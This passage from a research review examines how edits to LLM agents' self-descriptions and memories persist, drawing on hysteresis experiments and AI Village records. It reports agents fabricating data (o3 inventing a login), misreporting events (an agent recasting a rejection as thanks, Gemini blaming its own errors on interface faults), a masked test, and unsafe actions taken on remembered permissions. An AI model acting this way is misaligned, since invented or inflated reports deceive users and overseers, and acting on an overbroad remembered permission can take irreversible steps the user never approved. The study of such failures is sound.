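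The prompt may have encouraged this by asking the agent to compare two versions of itself, which invites a story about personal growth. Post-training may also favour such language. Running the simulation without personas, or without showing the original profile, would help to separate these causes, but the researchers have not yet done so.

We can't tell whether the profiles eventually settle. In the short runs, all eight agents that revised their profiles did so only once, so there is no later revision to compare with the first. In the longer runs, most agents died too early to tell; in the three runs with published figures, only three of 75 survived to the end. One agent, a water trader called Hale, revised its profile five times in a single run and came to describe itself as "capable of self-deception". In six of its nine runs, Hale died before it could reflect.

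The researchers also did not test whether agents acted differently after editing their profiles. The original profile stayed in the prompt throughout, where it could still influence the agents.

### Restoring an identity after memories have built up

Undoing an edit to an agent's self-description may not undo the edit's effects if the agent keeps memories from that time. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. Tallam replaced a self-description that told the agent to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty with one that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. While the new text was in place, the agent received five messages from users who wanted speed, and it could store these interactions in memory. Tallam then restored the original text but kept the memories.

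The agent gave advice on five ambiguous problems, such as whether to approve a contract with a vague clause. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
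| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

*Hysteresis* is the part of a change that remains after its original cause has gone. Tallam measures it as a ratio, using the scores for decisive style:

H = (restored − original) / (edited with memories − original) = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift remained after the restoration. The figure depends on which score is used, since the same calculation gives 0.65 for bias towards action and 0.94 for thoroughness. It is also imprecise because there were only five tasks, so changing one answer's score by one point in the restored condition would move the main ratio by 0.04.

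A more serious problem is that no control condition gives the same memories to an agent that has had the original self-description from the start. Such an agent would read exactly the same text as the restored agent, and a model with fixed weights responds only to its context, so the agent would also score about 5.4. That score could not be left over from an edit, because nobody would have edited the agent's identity.

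The edit could still have mattered indirectly, by affecting what the agent stored. An experimenter could test this by sending the same five messages to an agent with the original self-description and letting it write its own memories. If that agent also ended up near 5.4, the users' messages would explain the result without any edit. If it stayed near 2.0, the edited identity must have changed what went into memory.

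The messages make the first outcome quite plausible. In one, a user asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response". An agent that later gives short, decisive advice may be doing what its users asked. An operator might still want to undo that behaviour, but the behaviour would be a learned preference, not a failure to recover an identity.

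In a follow-up, Tallam tested two models from different developers, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten tasks. Tallam supplied the memory with 50 general technical questions and answers instead of user preferences, then measured the distance between the embedding of each answer and that of the original agent's answer to the same task. H, calculated from these distances, averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Haiku.

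These ratios do not show a replication, because the memories contained nothing from the time of the edit. The restored agent had the original self-description and 50 unrelated memories, just like an unedited agent. The distance must therefore come from reading the memories or from chance. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at first and 575 after the restoration, perhaps because it imitated the short answers in its memory. Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up cannot separate hysteresis from a general sensitivity to changes in the context.

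The follow-up also lacks a baseline for ordinary variation, because it compares the original agent's answer with itself, which always gives a distance of zero. The original agent answered each task with three random seeds, so the distances between those answers could serve as the baseline.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village

The AI Village offers a much longer record, though not a controlled one. Since April 2025, its operators have given a group of agents shared goals, a group chat and a computer each. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), an agent adds to its own notes after up to about 40 actions and rewrites them only when they become too long. In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky, one of the operators, explains that the agents read these notes at every step, so their personalities depend on what they decide to write down.

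Gemini 2.5 Pro often clicked in the wrong place and recorded the mistake as a fault in the interface. In Tekofsky's account, an agent with 37 recorded faults in memory expects the next misclick to be a fault too. When a human then points out that the interface works, the agent's memory contains one correction and 38 faults. On day 99, the agent published an appeal for help from a "trapped AI". An editor's note in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* attributes most of the bugs to the agent's own mistakes, although its terminal did have a real problem at one point. The agent had also emailed the operators' help desk and then ignored the reply. The operators fixed its computer and talked with it until it recovered.

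The pattern came back, and on day 252 the Village's director explained again that most of the problems were user error. This time the correction took up a good deal of space in the agent's memory, according to AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. The agent named the event "The Day 252 Operational Reset" and now blamed its own mistakes for all the faults it had catalogued. It still contacted the help desk about "game-breaking bugs" during a later chess tournament. By day 419, in May 2026, it was reporting an attack on its file system, though the cause was almost certainly an ordinary disk problem.

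In June 2026, the operators asked the other agents to help Gemini. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that these agents could talk to Gemini and take over its computer on request, and that they resolved the problem in nine minutes. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), Gemini withdrew its theory of an adversary after running network diagnostics that contradicted it.

The agent's profile page, AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, listed several routine code reviews in November. By then, the agent's description of itself blamed a series of failed code submissions on its own overconfidence. This suggests a lasting improvement, but we can't rule out a relapse from a few session titles. The June intervention also combined conversation, practical help and new evidence, so we can't tell which of them worked.

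The weights probably contributed to the pattern as well. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky says that Gemini 2.5's tendency to become sad seems fairly stable and that other people have run into it too. OpenAI's o3 shows more clearly how a model's habit and its memory can combine. In a test with a fresh memory, o3 could not open a Twitter account and made up a username and password, so the habit of inventing data did not need old memories. Tekofsky found that o3 tended to forget that it had invented such data and then treat it as real, which means that stored inventions could mislead it later.

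A small misreading can grow in the same way. Another Village agent received a polite rejection from a charity and summarised it as thanks for a contribution. The agents repeated and exaggerated the claim in later emails, eventually telling other charities that the tool was used around the world.

These accounts come from the operators, and some of the timeline pages are machine-written summaries. Nobody ran a second Gemini for the same year without the notes, so we cannot tell from the record how much of the pattern came from memory.

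### Ways of reversing a change

In principle, an operator can reverse any change in an agent whose weights stay fixed. If the operator restores an earlier version of the identity text, the memories and all other stored files, the model receives the same input as before and behaves the same way, apart from random variation. Tallam plans to restore the identity and clear the memory in a larger study, and notes that the result would match the original agent by construction. In practice, it is hard to remove the unwanted change without losing everything else the agent has learned.

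Restoring only the identity text keeps all the memories. This worked every time for the agent Paul, which spoke as Paul again as soon as its persona returned to the prompt. By contrast, Fraile Navarro found that contradicting the confused agent restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. In Tallam's first experiment, restoring the text was much less effective than it was for Paul. Perrier and Bennett propose a recovery score that is 1 when a correction fully restores the reference identity and 0 when it has no effect. For the decisive style scores, this would be 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

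The two results are compatible. In Paul's study, the agent recovered the name it used for itself, and its history contained no requests to be anyone else. Tallam measured how the agent worked, and its memories contained requests that conflicted with the restored text. Restoring an identity should therefore work best when nothing in memory contradicts it. The transplants by Alisch and colleagues also suggest that memories can make an agent behave very differently from its persona.

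Deleting memories removes such conflicts. For the agents in *The Memory Trap*, deleting the note would return them to how they behaved without memory, because they had no other record of the first session. Agents in real use have more places to store records. On day 419, several Village agents moved most of their notes to online repositories and kept only a short pointer in their official memory, so clearing that memory would leave most of the notes in place. An agent that still has the records behind a deleted rule may also write the rule again, which is the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues describe.

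Deleting a memory also does not undo what the agent has already done. For example, a masked test remains in the codebase, where another agent may read it as a correct statement of what the software should do.

Limiting the scope of a memory would keep the lesson but restrict where the agent applies it. Liang and colleagues suggest that a note should record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, and that the software should ask the user before treating a remembered preference as permission for an irreversible action. They did not test either idea, but some of their results are relevant to the first.

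Narrower wording did not help much. Notes with a scope rating of 2 or lower led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes rated 4. A rating of 2 is still broader than the typical instruction, so these notes were still too broad. But transcripts, which have exactly the right scope, also misled several models.

Whether a note contains a rule for the future may matter more than how broad it sounds. When Sonnet 4.6's memory file already held a long description of the user's unrelated interests, fewer of its new notes contained such a rule, and its unsafe-action rate fell from 80% to 53%. The notes with a rule were about as harmful as before, so those without one must have been much less harmful. Recording that a user waived confirmation for one deletion may therefore be safer than recording that the user dislikes confirmation. However, three other Claude models showed no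 comparable drop.

An operator could also leave the old memories in place and add a rule against the unwanted behaviour, but the agent may not follow it. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rule in its Village memory to check for its own earlier messages, yet it still sent duplicate feedback and concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 responded to the same problem with a script that blocks duplicate messages by requiring the agent to fill in a short form before it posts. A script like this, or a required confirmation before a payment, does not depend on the model remembering the rule or choosing to apply it.
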